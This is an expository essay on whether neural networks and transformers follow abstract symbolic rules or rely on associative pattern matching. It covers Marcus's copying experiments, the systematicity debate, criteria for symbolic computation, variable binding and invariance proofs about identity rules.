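# Testing whether a neural network computes with symbols, and what the answer explains about its behaviour

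## Rules, associations and the explanation of behaviour

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit adds up the activity arriving from other units and passes on a result. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights, example by example, until the network gives the right outputs, so no programmer writes down how to do the task. When a network succeeds at a task that a person would describe with a rule, such as adding two numbers or copying a string of letters, it is therefore unclear whether the network uses that rule. It may instead rely on similarities between the new input and its training examples. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued about this since the 1980s.

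An abstract rule is a rule that mentions no specific input. Associative pattern matching means answering from learned links between particular inputs, or inputs that resemble them, and outputs. Symbolic computation means storing symbols in a memory, reading and writing them, and applying rules to them regardless of which symbols they are, as an ordinary computer does. Researchers disagree about how to define "symbolic".

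### Copying with and without a rule

*Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* (Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan, 2022) compares two systems. One uses a list of pairs that maps a to a and b to b, and the other uses a rule that maps any input to itself. The two behave identically as long as the only inputs are a and b. Given c, the system with the rule returns c. The list has no entry for c, so the system that relies on it gives no answer, guesses, or returns whatever it has stored for the letter most like c.

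The copying rule would still be abstract in a machine that could only recognise a and b, because a rule is abstract if it doesn't refer to particular inputs. Every real machine has a finite vocabulary, so that shouldn't count against a rule. As a result, behaviour alone can't always show whether a machine uses a rule or a list.

In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus (2003) tried a version of the copying task on real networks. The training examples are four-digit strings, each paired with itself: 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000. When people are asked for the output for 1111, they nearly always answer 1111. But the last digit was 0 in every training example, so "copy the first three digits and then write 0" fits the evidence just as well.

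| Input | In the training examples? | Copy every digit | Copy three digits, then write 0 | Look up the stored pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | yes | 1010 | 1010 | 1010 |
| 1100 | no | 1100 | 1100 | no entry |
| 1111 | no | 1111 | 1110 | no entry |

When Marcus trained a simple network to copy four-digit binary strings, using only strings ending in 0, it generally answered 1110 when given 1111. Back-propagation, the standard learning algorithm, explains why. In its usual form it changes the weight of a link by Δw = η · δ · x, where x is the activity of the unit at the start of the link, δ is the error signal at the far end and η is a fixed step size. If the last input digit is always 0, then x is always 0 for the links leaving that unit, and their weights never change. The algorithm also adjusts the links into each output unit using only that unit's error, so learning to copy the first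 three digits does not teach the network to copy the fourth.

Marcus does not call this a malfunction, because a final 1 never occurs in the training data and the network extends that pattern in a mathematically reasonable way. He also does not conclude that networks cannot follow rules. A network with one input unit that holds a whole number, and a single link of weight 1.0 to one output unit, will copy any number. Whether a network can follow a rule therefore depends in large part on how the designer encodes the input.

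The middle row of the table matters most for testing. The string 1100 is new, yet a network that never learned to copy gets it right, because 1100 resembles the training examples in the one respect that matters. It comes from the training distribution, the range of inputs from which the training examples came, while 1111 lies outside it. A network can therefore score perfectly on new inputs from the training distribution without having learned the rule. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) returns to the example and adds that extra units or layers did not change the outcome for this kind of network.

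### The parts of a language model

Most recent work on the question concerns a different design, the transformer, which underlies today's large language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the standard description in *Speech and Language Processing*. A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer) that the model learns during training. Tokens with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings.

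Each position in the text has a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which begins as the token's embedding. These lists pass through a stack of layers, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more. The components of each layer read from the stream and add their results back into it.

A transformer processes text mainly with two kinds of component, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a "query" at the current token and a "key" at that token and each earlier one, scores how well the query matches each key, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds up those tokens' "values", a third set of numbers, in proportion to the weights. Each layer has several heads side by side. An MLP processes each position separately, using two sets of learned weights with a simple non-linear step between them.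 Marcus's networks were MLPs alone, without the other parts of a transformer. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

Training usually happens in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in text, often across trillions of tokens. In fine-tuning, engineers train the same model further on a smaller set of examples of a particular task.

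Pre-training makes it harder to tell whether a model copies by rule. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to copy strings of a's and b's and then test it on c. The letter is new to the task, but it appeared constantly in the pre-training data, so the model already has an embedding for it. If that embedding resembles the embedding of a, the links the model learned for a may partly work for c as well. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues point out that this behaviour would look like abstraction but still depend on which tokens happen to have similar embeddings. The rule explanation therefore needs to be compared with a system that has no rule but still generalises to tokens with similar enough embeddings, because ruling out a simple list with no entry for c is not enough.

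### What each account predicts

If a network copies by rule, an observer can predict its output for a string that nobody has tried. If it makes a mistake, some step of the procedure went wrong, perhaps because the string was too long to keep track of. Swapping one letter for another should make no difference. If the network copies by association, the observer needs to know what was in the training examples and which inputs the network treats as alike. Errors should be concentrated among inputs that don't resemble the training examples closely enough, and may well depend on which letters appear.

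Marcus mentions a system for learning arithmetic that could add up a row of ones correctly up to a total of six, but failed at seven and above. This is about what one would expect if the system had learned particular sums. It would make no sense if the system were following an adding procedure, because a programmer who writes a loop does not expect it to work for six passes and fail on the next.

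Psychologists had the same problem with animals. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) recounts the history of a task in which an animal sees a pair of items, such as two red shapes, and must choose another pair that matches it, such as two blue shapes instead of a red one and a blue one. Researchers had taken success as a sign that the animal could reason about "same" and "different". Then Mike Young and his colleagues showed that certain animals solved the task by responding to how varied the set of items was, without comparing any relations. The animals' scores were genuine, but the explanation for them was wrong, so it could not support predictions about tasks where responding to variety and comparing relations lead to different choices.

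Researchers have often described BERT, an early transformer from Google, as building syntax trees (diagrams of how the words of a sentence group into phrases) or assigning roles such as agent and patient. In 2021 Liu and colleagues credited it with syntactic, semantic, commonsense and logical "knowledge". Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues accept that word if it means know-how, that is, that the model does well on tasks people describe as logical. If the word is instead a claim about what goes on inside the model, it also requires that the model would have failed without the rule attributed to it. They found that earlier studies had generally not supplied evidence for this.

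A syntax tree may be the right description of what BERT does. If BERT works out who did what to whom from grammatical structure, it should also do so for unfamiliar names and improbable events, whereas a system that relies on which words usually go together should have trouble with "the mouse chased the cat". Good scores on ordinary sentences don't test either prediction, so they aren't enough reason to adopt the tree.

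### From systematicity to present-day models

The dispute took its modern form in 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. Their argument, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, starts from systematicity, their term for the fact that people who can understand some sentences can also understand certain others. For example, anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John".

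Native English speakers who can say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat can also say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Someone who learned English by memorising a huge phrase book might be able to say only the first. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain native speakers' ability by proposing that sentences have parts. If "John" and "Mary" are both noun phrases, and a noun phrase, a verb and a noun phrase make a sentence, then anyone who has mastered that pattern can form both "John sees Mary" and "Mary sees John". They argue that thoughts show the same symmetry and so must have parts too. Since nothing in the design of a network requires it to represent John, Mary and seeing as separate parts, they conclude that networks are at best an account of how the brain implements a symbolic system.

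The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa denied that symbols guarantee systematicity. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) retells his argument, using the example of a machine that computes over the symbols John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Even if the machine can build "John loves Mary" from these symbols, it doesn't follow that it can build "Mary loves John". In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) accept that one can rig a symbolic system so that a certain name may only come first, but they reply that this takes an extra clause in the grammar, which a systematic system doesn't need. That seems right, but it is an argument about which theory is simpler, which is weaker than a proof that only symbols can produce systematicity.

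They also insist that the issue is why speakers have the abilities they do, not how well they perform. Suppose a language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could perform flawlessly with a bare list of the four, but the list cannot explain why every speaker knows all four sentences and nobody knows just three. Vegner and colleagues make the same distinction between systematic behaviour and systematic representations, and observe that machine-learning benchmarks mostly test the behaviour but are presented as answering a challenge about the representations.

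Marcus moved the argument towards learning. He was interested in what he called algebraic rules, which are relations between variables, or placeholders that can take any value, as in "to form the progressive, add -ing to the verb". Variable binding is the temporary link between a placeholder and its value. He and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", and then new syllables that either kept or broke the pattern. The infants looked longer when "wo fe fe" broke it, though they had heard none of those syllables before. A well-known network for predicting the next word did worse on a comparable problem. After training on "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", it could not complete "a blicket is a", even when it had been trained on other sentences containing "blicket".

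For years, sceptics could point to tests that networks failed, but that is largely no longer true. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) collect evidence that networks now do many things that once seemed to require symbols. Image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. About 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. They acknowledge failures, such as safety behaviour that changes with capitalisation or spelling, but argue that behaviours that networks can produce are no longer good evidence for symbols in human minds. They allow that the networks may succeed by implementing symbolic systems internally, which outputs alone would not reveal.

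One of their cases is a small transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni described in *Nature* in 2023. They trained it on many miniature languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times", to give it practice in inferring an operation from a few examples. Lake and Baroni presented it as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also tested how many times the network could learn to repeat a disc. Every operation in training had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn to repeat a disc two to eight times, though less accurately as the number rose, but it could not learn to repeat it once or nine times. Outside the training range, it failed even when the prompt contained the answer and it only had to copy it. A new version trained without operations of length four could not reliably handle them,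 even though its training included lengths three and five. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on these variants, but they strongly doubt that people would behave this way.

The errors also depended on colour. On one kind of string containing a colour word that the examples had shown only by itself, the network was right 62% of the time when the colour was green and 16% of the time when it was yellow. Shuffling the examples narrowed the differences between colours but did not remove them. A rule for repeating and rearranging discs does not depend on their colour, so it cannot account for these differences.

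## Deciding what would count as symbolic

The disc network's uneven errors on green and yellow are evidence against it being symbolic if "symbolic" means following rules that ignore colour. But if the word means having the same kind of memory as an ordinary computer, the errors are irrelevant, because a machine with that kind of memory could still run one instruction for green and another for yellow. Researchers who choose a definition only after seeing the scores can therefore reach either conclusion.

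Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues found that researchers on language models seldom defined "symbolic", and that the definitions they did give conflicted. Most of the criteria in use describe features typical of symbolic systems, but some symbolic systems lack these features and some non-symbolic systems have them.

### Criteria with counterexamples

Human readability is not a reliable criterion for symbolic computation, even though people can read a logical formula and usually can't read a list of network activities. Networks can contain readable features too. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, recall an analysis that located a component for the Golden Gate Bridge inside a network. Strengthening it made the network's output refer repeatedly to the bridge. The component has a clear meaning, but it is not evidence of a rule.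 Conversely, a symbolic program could be too long for anyone to follow.

Manual programming is also a poor test of whether a computation is symbolic, because it concerns where the computation came from, not what kind it is. Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, infers a symbolic program from a few examples of what the user wants, without a programmer writing it. Conversely, an engineer could type in a long list of input-output pairs by hand, and looking up answers in that list would not be symbolic computation.

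Meaning doesn't separate symbolic systems from neural networks, because networks can also manipulate items that have meanings. Some philosophers hold that a symbol has to stand for something, but Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer doesn't require this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* points out that Turing required only that there be finitely many basic symbols and that the machine be able to write them into memory. The strings of a's and b's in a copying task mean nothing, yet it still makes sense to ask whether a network copies them by rule.

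Discreteness doesn't reliably distinguish symbolic computation from other kinds. The perceptron, a simple network from the 1950s, can use discrete values without being symbolic, and symbolic computation can be analogue. Discreteness looks like a promising criterion because computers work with 0s and 1s, while networks mostly work with continuous quantities.

Another criterion comes from mathematics, where an expression is symbolic if it contains variables in place of particular numbers. In 2020 Guillaume Lample and François Charton trained a transformer on equations of this sort and treated its success as a sign of symbolic computation. But the variables were in the model's input and output text, which doesn't show that anything inside the model worked as a variable. The criterion is also too narrow, because a program that sorts names into alphabetical order contains no equations and is as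 symbolic as any other program.

Most tests rely on the remaining criterion, generalisation. One group counted a model as reasoning symbolically if it could infer things it had not explicitly seen in pre-training. Marcus sets a stricter standard, which requires success outside the training distribution. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues object that associative systems can also generalise, sometimes beyond the training distribution. They add that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio aims to improve generalisation without using symbols.

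Failure to generalise is not decisive either. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, give the example of naive Bayes, a statistical method that represents its categories and features explicitly. If nearly every example of a category was red in training, the method is unlikely to put a blue example in that category, so it can misclassify the example even though it has symbols. Griffiths and colleagues ask for more diagnostic tasks together with a better understanding of what networks do internally, and this example suggests why the tasks alone may not be enough.

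### A separate memory, and rules without particular inputs

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues keep two criteria. The architectural one is that a symbolic system has a memory and a separate processor that reads from it and writes to it. In Turing's model, the memory is a tape and the processor is a head that moves along it. In an ordinary computer, they are the memory unit and the central processor. Symbols are the units that the processor stores and manipulates.

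Trettenbrein (2016), in *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory*, contrasts a machine that has a read/write memory with a finite-state machine, which stores information about the past only by changing its own state. To store any string of four letters, a finite-state machine needs a different state for each of the 26⁴ = 456,976 possible strings. A machine with a read/write memory needs four places that each hold a letter, plus some way to write a letter, find it again and bring it back to the processor.

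The psychologist Randy Gallistel and Adam King built a theory of animal minds on this difference in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009). One of their examples is the western scrub jay, which remembers what food it hid, where and when it hid it, and whether it has emptied the store. The bird can use these records to work out whether the food has probably rotted, or how to get from one store to another. Nobody could list in advance all the combinations of records it might need. Gallistel and King conclude that only a memory from which a processor can fetch any record would work.

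The other criterion is the use of abstract rules, and variable binding is their clearest form. Marcus breaks symbol manipulation into variables, instances, bindings and operations. In y = x + 2, x is a variable, 3 is an instance it might take, the temporary link between x and 3 is a binding, and addition is an operation. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) explain in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* that an ordinary computer treats the variable as an address and stores the value there. The instruction "add 2 to whatever is stored here" then works for any number, including those the machine has never processed. The memory also preserves the binding for as long as the program needs it, whatever else changes.

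A typical computer program meets both criteria, but a system can meet one without the other. A machine with an excellent memory might run only instructions that each handle one specific symbol, such as "if you read a, write a" and "if you read b, write b". Marcus's copying network, which has a single link of weight 1.0, can copy any number but has no memory to write to.

### Can an entangled network hold a rule?

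Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues argue that the two criteria are connected. They start from Gallistel and King's claim that the internal states of a neural network are entangled, meaning that what one part conveys depends on many others, perhaps all of them, and a change in one place has effects everywhere. If so, no part of the network can serve as a memory while another serves as the processor. The network also can't keep a rule separate from information about the current input, because each input affects the whole system. But an abstract rule has to stay the same whatever the input is. A system with abstract rules must therefore have one component that holds the rule in memory and another that holds the input, and the two must interact without merging.

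The copying network is a problem for this argument because it separates what persists from what varies, even though it has no memory it can write to. Its rule is in the weight, and the number to be copied is in the activity of a unit. Giving it a 7 changes the activity but leaves the weight at 1.0. The same is true of any network whose weights stay fixed after training. The input changes the activities, which may be thoroughly entangled with one another, but not the weights.

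Fodor and Pylyshyn, who are critics of connectionist models, also hold that a symbolic machine need not store its rules. An engineer can wire in the entire program if the machine never needs to inspect or change it. Only the symbols that the machine writes on its tape or stores in its registers must be explicit. On their view, then, failing to find a stored copy of the rule in a network does not show that the network is non-symbolic.

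The claim about entanglement has its own difficulty, because information can be spread out and still be recoverable. Trettenbrein gives a version of the worry that goes back to Pavlov's conditioning experiments. The strength of an association depends on several features of the animal's experience, and these can't be recovered once they are combined into a single strength. This is true when the strength is a single number, but several features can be recovered from a list of numbers.

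McCoy and colleagues encode pairs of letters by setting A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, so CA becomes [3, 1]. If we replace these two numbers with their sum and difference, CA becomes [4, 2], and each number depends on both letters. The 4 alone could have come from AC, BB or CA, which is Trettenbrein's problem. But the two numbers together are enough to recover the original pair, since (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1.

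Larger structures work in the same way. McCoy and colleagues use the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. Each element of a structure (a "filler") has a list of numbers f, and each position (a "role") has a list r. The encoding of the whole structure is

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, Σ adds up the results for all the filler-role pairs, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the total. In the basic version, before W and b come in, a simple linear calculation recovers the filler in each role exactly, provided that no role's list is a weighted sum of the others.

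Real language models seem to do something close to this. McCoy and colleagues found that such encodings closely approximate the internal representations of seven models. They could also edit a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. This is good evidence that distributed representations can have separable parts. But it concerns words and their positions, and a model could represent those separately while still processing each word through associations specific to that word.

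Gallistel and King's opponents have also argued that networks can have memories. The Brains Blog's *challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), a review by a philosopher whom they cite, argues that a digital computer is itself a specialised neural network, since its logic gates are units joined by links, and that it binds variables without trouble. This is right if "neural network" covers anything built from simple connected units, but we learn little from it about networks that get their structure from training.

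A model of the desert ant is an example of the same point with more ordinary materials. The ant wanders in search of food and then heads straight back to its nest, so it must keep a running record of its journey. Mole (2014), in *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant*, describes a network by Ulysses Bernardet and colleagues that keeps this record in 36 columns of 100 cells, one column for each ten degrees of the compass. As the ant walks, the column for its direction receives signals at a rate that depends on the ant's speed, and each signal has a 5% chance of switching on any given cell in that column. Cells stay on, so the number of active cells tracks the distance covered in that direction. Other units read the columns and calculate the way home. The network was off by around 20 degrees on the paths of real ants, about as much as the ants themselves. Mole limits his defence to this simple ability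 and grants that Gallistel is probably right about more sophisticated ones.

Bernardet's group designed that memory, but Wu and colleagues report a transformer that acquired one through training. They gave the model short programs containing lines such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, and asked for the value of z. It learned to use its residual stream as addressable memory, with attention heads carrying values from one position to another. When the researchers put a different number at the relevant points in the stream, the model answered with that number.

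The bridging argument therefore fails as a general proof about networks. A weaker claim still holds: whatever embodies an abstract rule must stay the same while inputs change. We have to examine a particular network to find out whether it also has a read/write memory, and Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues themselves accept that theory can't rule one out.

### Looking for matching parts

Marcus thinks the only way to decide whether a network manipulates symbols is to ask whether its components map onto those of symbol manipulation, roughly as chemistry maps onto physics. He considers symbols themselves commonplace, since even an output unit that stands for a word is a symbol in his sense. The interesting parts are the variables, the bindings and the operations. In the copying task, these would be a component that stands for "the first digit", a temporary link between it and a 0 or 1, and an operation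 that writes out the linked digit.

Designers' descriptions are a poor guide to whether a system uses symbols. In 2019 OpenAI presented a system that solved a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. A conventional symbolic algorithm chose the moves, while a neural network controlled the hand. By Marcus's count, the paper used the word "neural" 13 times and never used "symbolic". Training might also produce a symbol manipulator without anyone noticing.

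This approach has the advantage of not prejudging the dispute. If the parts match, the network is one way of building a symbolic system, and if they don't, it is a real alternative to one. But failing to find a mapping proves little, because the right one may be hard to discover. Finding one also proves little without strict rules for what counts as a match. Marcus doesn't supply those rules, which came from later work on formal mappings between networks and algorithms.

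### Fodor's theory as a set of software tests

Lovering and Pavlick tried to make the requirements concrete by turning parts of Fodor's 1998 theory of concepts into unit tests, the short checks programmers use to confirm that software behaves as specified. In this theory, concepts apply to things in the world, combine to make other concepts, and cause thought and behaviour. The tests don't specify how a system must store its concepts, so a network could pass without anything resembling a tape.

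Lovering and Pavlick tested five image networks, three of them pre-trained, on naming pictures of simple shapes. Each of the 18 made-up categories combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. A "dax", for instance, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with smooth edges. They used linear classifiers, which use weighted sums of a network's internal values, both to name the category and to detect its parts.

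When the researchers changed one feature of a picture and held the rest constant, the networks gave the right name about 98% of the time. In a harder version, 99% of the training pictures in each category shared a colour. The pre-trained networks still reached about 75% on pictures that broke the link between category and colour, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

The researchers then tested whether "horizontal" is the same concept in a dax as in a category of rectangles. A classifier trained to detect layout only on smooth ovals was right about 75% of the time on other combinations of shape and edge, and more varied training improved its accuracy. Layout, shape and edge were also largely separable. After the researchers removed the layout information, classifiers could no longer detect layout but could usually still detect shape and edge.

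Lovering and Pavlick then checked whether the networks' answers depended on these parts. Removing the layout should have left the classifier that names the category guessing among the three layouts, with a score of 33%. Its score stayed far above that in all five networks. Removing more information damaged everything, including the parts that should have survived.

This is the most important of the four tests, because a classifier can detect information that the network doesn't use to produce its answers. But the failure is hard to interpret. The removal method deleted only information that a linear classifier can use, and in the main experiments only the most prominent pattern, so it may have left some of the layout behind. Alternatively, a network might store "horizontal oval" as a separate symbol, in addition to "horizontal" and "oval", and choose the name from the combined symbol. Whether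 that fits Fodor's theory depends on whether the symbols for the parts produce the combined symbol.

Lovering and Pavlick examined successive layers for signs that the networks build whole categories from their parts. The parts became detectable before the categories, and the overall error rates were roughly as expected if the categories were built from the parts. But for most of the networks, the classifiers for parts and categories made mistakes on different pictures until the final layer. This mismatch is inconclusive, because two classifiers that are both guessing will disagree about individual pictures whether or not they rely on the same information. Lovering and Pavlick accept that a better removal tool might change the verdict for the same networks.

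Lovering and Pavlick's tests also don't cover structures in which order matters, as they acknowledge, and better tools wouldn't fix this. A dax has the same parts whatever order they are listed in, so the task never requires a network to tell "John saw Mary" from "Mary saw John". A network could therefore pass all the tests without being able to bind a variable.

The definitions call for different evidence, and correct answers are not enough for any of them:

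| Meaning of "symbolic" | Evidence needed | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Has a memory separate from its processor | Places inside the system that it writes to and later reads from, using the same machinery for different contents | A readable feature inside the network |
| Uses abstract rules | The same operation on any symbol, plus grounds for thinking that a system without the rule would fail | Success on new inputs that resemble the training examples |
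| Binds variables | A placeholder whose value researchers can replace, with the output following the new value | Signs of the placeholder and the value, with no link between them |
| Has parts that match those of symbol manipulation (Marcus) | Components that work together as variables, instances, bindings and operations do | The designers' description of the system |
| Has concepts in Fodor's sense (Lovering and Pavlick) | Reusable, separable parts that cause the system's answers | A classifier that can detect the parts |

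## Working out what a network could score without the rule

The inference from a high score to an abstract rule has three premises, and earlier studies had generally left the third unsupported. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues set it out as follows:

1. Rule R describes task T.
2. Model M succeeds at T.
3. M would fail at T if it had not internalised R.
4. Therefore, M has internalised R.

The first two steps don't imply the conclusion. For example, a printed multiplication table does no addition, even though the rule "add seven to itself eight times" describes one of its entries.

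The third premise is about how a different system would have performed, so more correct answers from M on the same task do nothing to support it. It is also vague, because a system can lack a rule in many ways. A list of stored answers, a network that treats similar tokens alike and a network that responds to a statistical quirk of the examples would all get different scores. Researchers therefore need to specify the alternative system and estimate the highest score it could reach. This score is the baseline without the rule, and M's score is evidence for the rule to the extent that it exceeds the baseline.

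### Can behaviour exclude every associative explanation?

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues call non-symbolic explanations unfalsifiable. Their main example is embedding similarity, which could explain why a network that learned to copy "a" also copies "c".

Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of the numbers in a token's embedding, and training sets the weights so that a scores 1. If the embedding of c is 0.8 times the embedding of a, plus a part that adds nothing to the weighted sum, c scores 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.5, the network treats c the same as a, though it has learned nothing about letters in general. Some researchers have proposed this kind of explanation for how multilingual BERT can carry what it learns in one language over to another.

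Similarity is less obviously useful for judging whether two tokens are identical, since cc need not resemble aa. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that the network might compare the two tokens' embeddings component by component. If the embeddings of two different tokens are (0, 1) and (1, 0), comparing the first with itself means comparing 0 with 0 and 1 with 1, and comparing the second with itself means making the same two comparisons in the other order. A network that learned these comparisons from the first token could therefore recognise a repetition of the second. They offer this as a possible explanation of why T5, an older transformer from Google, did well on letters absent from its fine-tuning examples, but do not claim to have shown that T5 works this way.

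*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a system for visual puzzles that works roughly like this. It reads only corresponding bits of two objects' codes and looks up each pair of bits in a shared table. An unseen object has an unfamiliar code, but each of its bits still either matches the corresponding bit of another object's code or doesn't. The system lost little accuracy when the number of training objects was extremely small, but on unseen shapes its accuracy fell about as much as that of the transformers it was compared with.

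It's debatable whether component comparison is an alternative to a rule. A table that treats 0 and 0 as a match, and 1 and 1 as a match, doesn't refer to any particular token. Applying the table to every component seems to satisfy Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues' own definition of an abstract rule for tokens. The table is specific only to the component values 0 and 1, so it might fail on a token with a component of 0.5.

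The claim that non-symbolic explanations are unfalsifiable is correct if it covers every possible one, but then it isn't very informative. A long enough list of stored answers fits any finite set of results, and a sceptic can always invent another associative mechanism. Defenders of rules can likewise blame any error on a full memory or a misread input.

Specific associative explanations do make predictions. If the network succeeds on c because c's embedding resembles a's, it should do worse on letters with less similar embeddings. If the network compares components, unfamiliar component values should cause errors. Researchers who control the embeddings can test both predictions without looking inside the network. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues' weaker claim, that nobody has yet falsified the associative explanations of T5's success, is much easier to defend.

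For some networks, it's possible to prove what would happen without running any tests. The proof needs a precise description of the architecture, the encoding of the inputs, the learning algorithm and the training examples.

### A proof about YY and YZ

Suppose someone learns that AA, GG, LL and MM are good words, and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad. Asked about YY and YZ, most people immediately say that YY is good and YZ is bad. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, proved that a large class of learning algorithms can't make this distinction. Their theorem generalises a result from Tupper and Shahriari (2016), in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*

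Let D be a set of training examples, each consisting of a word and a rating, and let L(D, w) be the rating that a learner gives to word w after training on D. Let τ be a transformation that turns words into other words. Applying τ to D changes the words but leaves their ratings alone. The theorem has two conditions:

- The transformation leaves the training data unchanged: τ(D) = D.
- Transforming both the training data and the test word leaves the learner's rating unchanged: L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

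If both hold, the learner gives w and τ(w) the same rating. The proof takes one line:

L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w)

The first step replaces D with τ(D), which the first condition allows because the two are the same data. The second step follows from the second condition.

To apply the theorem to YY and YZ, let τ swap Y and Z when either is the second letter of a word, and leave all other words unchanged. If Y and Z never appear in training, τ doesn't change the training data, so the first condition holds. Since τ turns YY into YZ, any learner that meets the second condition must give the two words the same rating.

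Whether a network meets the second condition depends on how the designer encodes letters. In one-hot encoding, each letter has its own input unit, which is 1 when that letter is present and 0 otherwise. A two-letter word then takes 52 units, and τ only swaps the last two. Nothing in the design of an ordinary network treats those two units differently. Both are always 0 during training, so back-propagation gives their links no update from the examples. If training also includes a penalty on large weights, it shrinks both sets of links in the same way, so they differ only because of their random starting values.

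Because of random initialisation, a single trained network may well rate YY above YZ by luck. But under the theorem for randomly initialised networks, the two ratings have the same probability distribution, so if the network calls YY good with probability p, it also calls YZ good with probability p. It is right about YY with probability p and about YZ with probability 1 − p, so the baseline is an average accuracy of exactly 50% on the pair. More hidden layers or more examples without Y and Z don't change this.

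Brugiapaglia and colleagues extend the result to orthonormal codes, in which each letter is a vector of length one, perpendicular to the vector for every other letter. Any penalty must then be on squared weights, because a penalty on their absolute values can break the symmetry. With one-hot codes, the result holds with either penalty. The result also covers recurrent networks, which read the letters one after another using the same weights, as long as there is no penalty on the input weights. Reusing weights lets such a network transfer what it learned about a letter from one position to another, but this doesn't help with a letter that appeared in neither position.

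For codes that are merely linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), the theorem applies only if training without a penalty finds a unique best set of weights, which Brugiapaglia and colleagues say is unlikely in practice.

### Why the encoding changes the result

Tupper and Shahriari tested the prediction by training networks with one to three hidden layers on the 24 matching words from AA to XX and 48 random words with two different letters. They repeated the experiment 40 times for each network. With one-hot codes, AA scored near 1 on average, while YY and ZZ scored about 0.3. The scores for YY, ZZ, YZ and ZY were statistically indistinguishable. A third of the training words were matching words, so 0.3 is roughly what we'd expect from a learner that had no information about the new letters and used the overall proportion instead.

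They also used distributed codes, in which each letter is a random string of 26 bits. Brugiapaglia and colleagues later added a third, orthogonal code. Results with the orthogonal code matched the theorem's prediction, while networks using distributed codes generalised partially to new letters.

Distributed codes help because letters share bits. Although Y is new, each bit in its code has almost certainly been on in some of the 24 training letters, so training has adjusted the links from that bit. In every matching word, each bit of the first letter equals the corresponding bit of the second. A network can learn some of these regularities and apply them to YY. Usually, no transformation of the kind the theorem requires swaps Y and Z while leaving the other codes unchanged.

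The training codes still limit this generalisation. Brugiapaglia and colleagues construct new input vectors perpendicular to the codes of all 24 training letters. The theorem applies to these vectors even when the letters have distributed codes, so the network can't distinguish a pair of identical vectors from a pair of different ones. The vectors don't stand for letters, but the network accepts them as inputs, and a learner that could apply "same" to any input would classify the pairs correctly.

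When codes overlap, the right baseline can be far above 50%. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that networks trained with ordinary back-propagation can generalise on equality tasks if their inputs have distributed representations. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) worked out how many training symbols this takes. They trained an MLP with one hidden layer to judge whether two symbols, z and z′, each a list of d numbers, were identical. The training pairs used only L random symbols, and every test pair used new ones.

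Four hidden units are enough to solve this task. Together they can compute

f = |S(z + z′)| − ρ|S(z − z′)|

where S adds up the numbers in a list and ρ is a positive constant. A positive f means "same". If z and z′ are identical, the second term is zero and f is positive. If they differ, the two terms tend to be of similar size, and a large ρ makes f negative with probability (2/π) arctan ρ. For ρ = 10, this is about 94%.

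Training may or may not find a solution like this. Tong and Pehlevan distinguish a "rich" regime, in which training changes the hidden units a lot, from a "lazy" one, in which the hidden units stay close to their random starting state. For the rich regime, they estimate the accuracy on new symbols as

½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 91% with three training symbols and 97% with five, whatever the length of the lists, and their simulations closely matched the estimate. In the lazy regime, the number of symbols needed may grow with the square of d.

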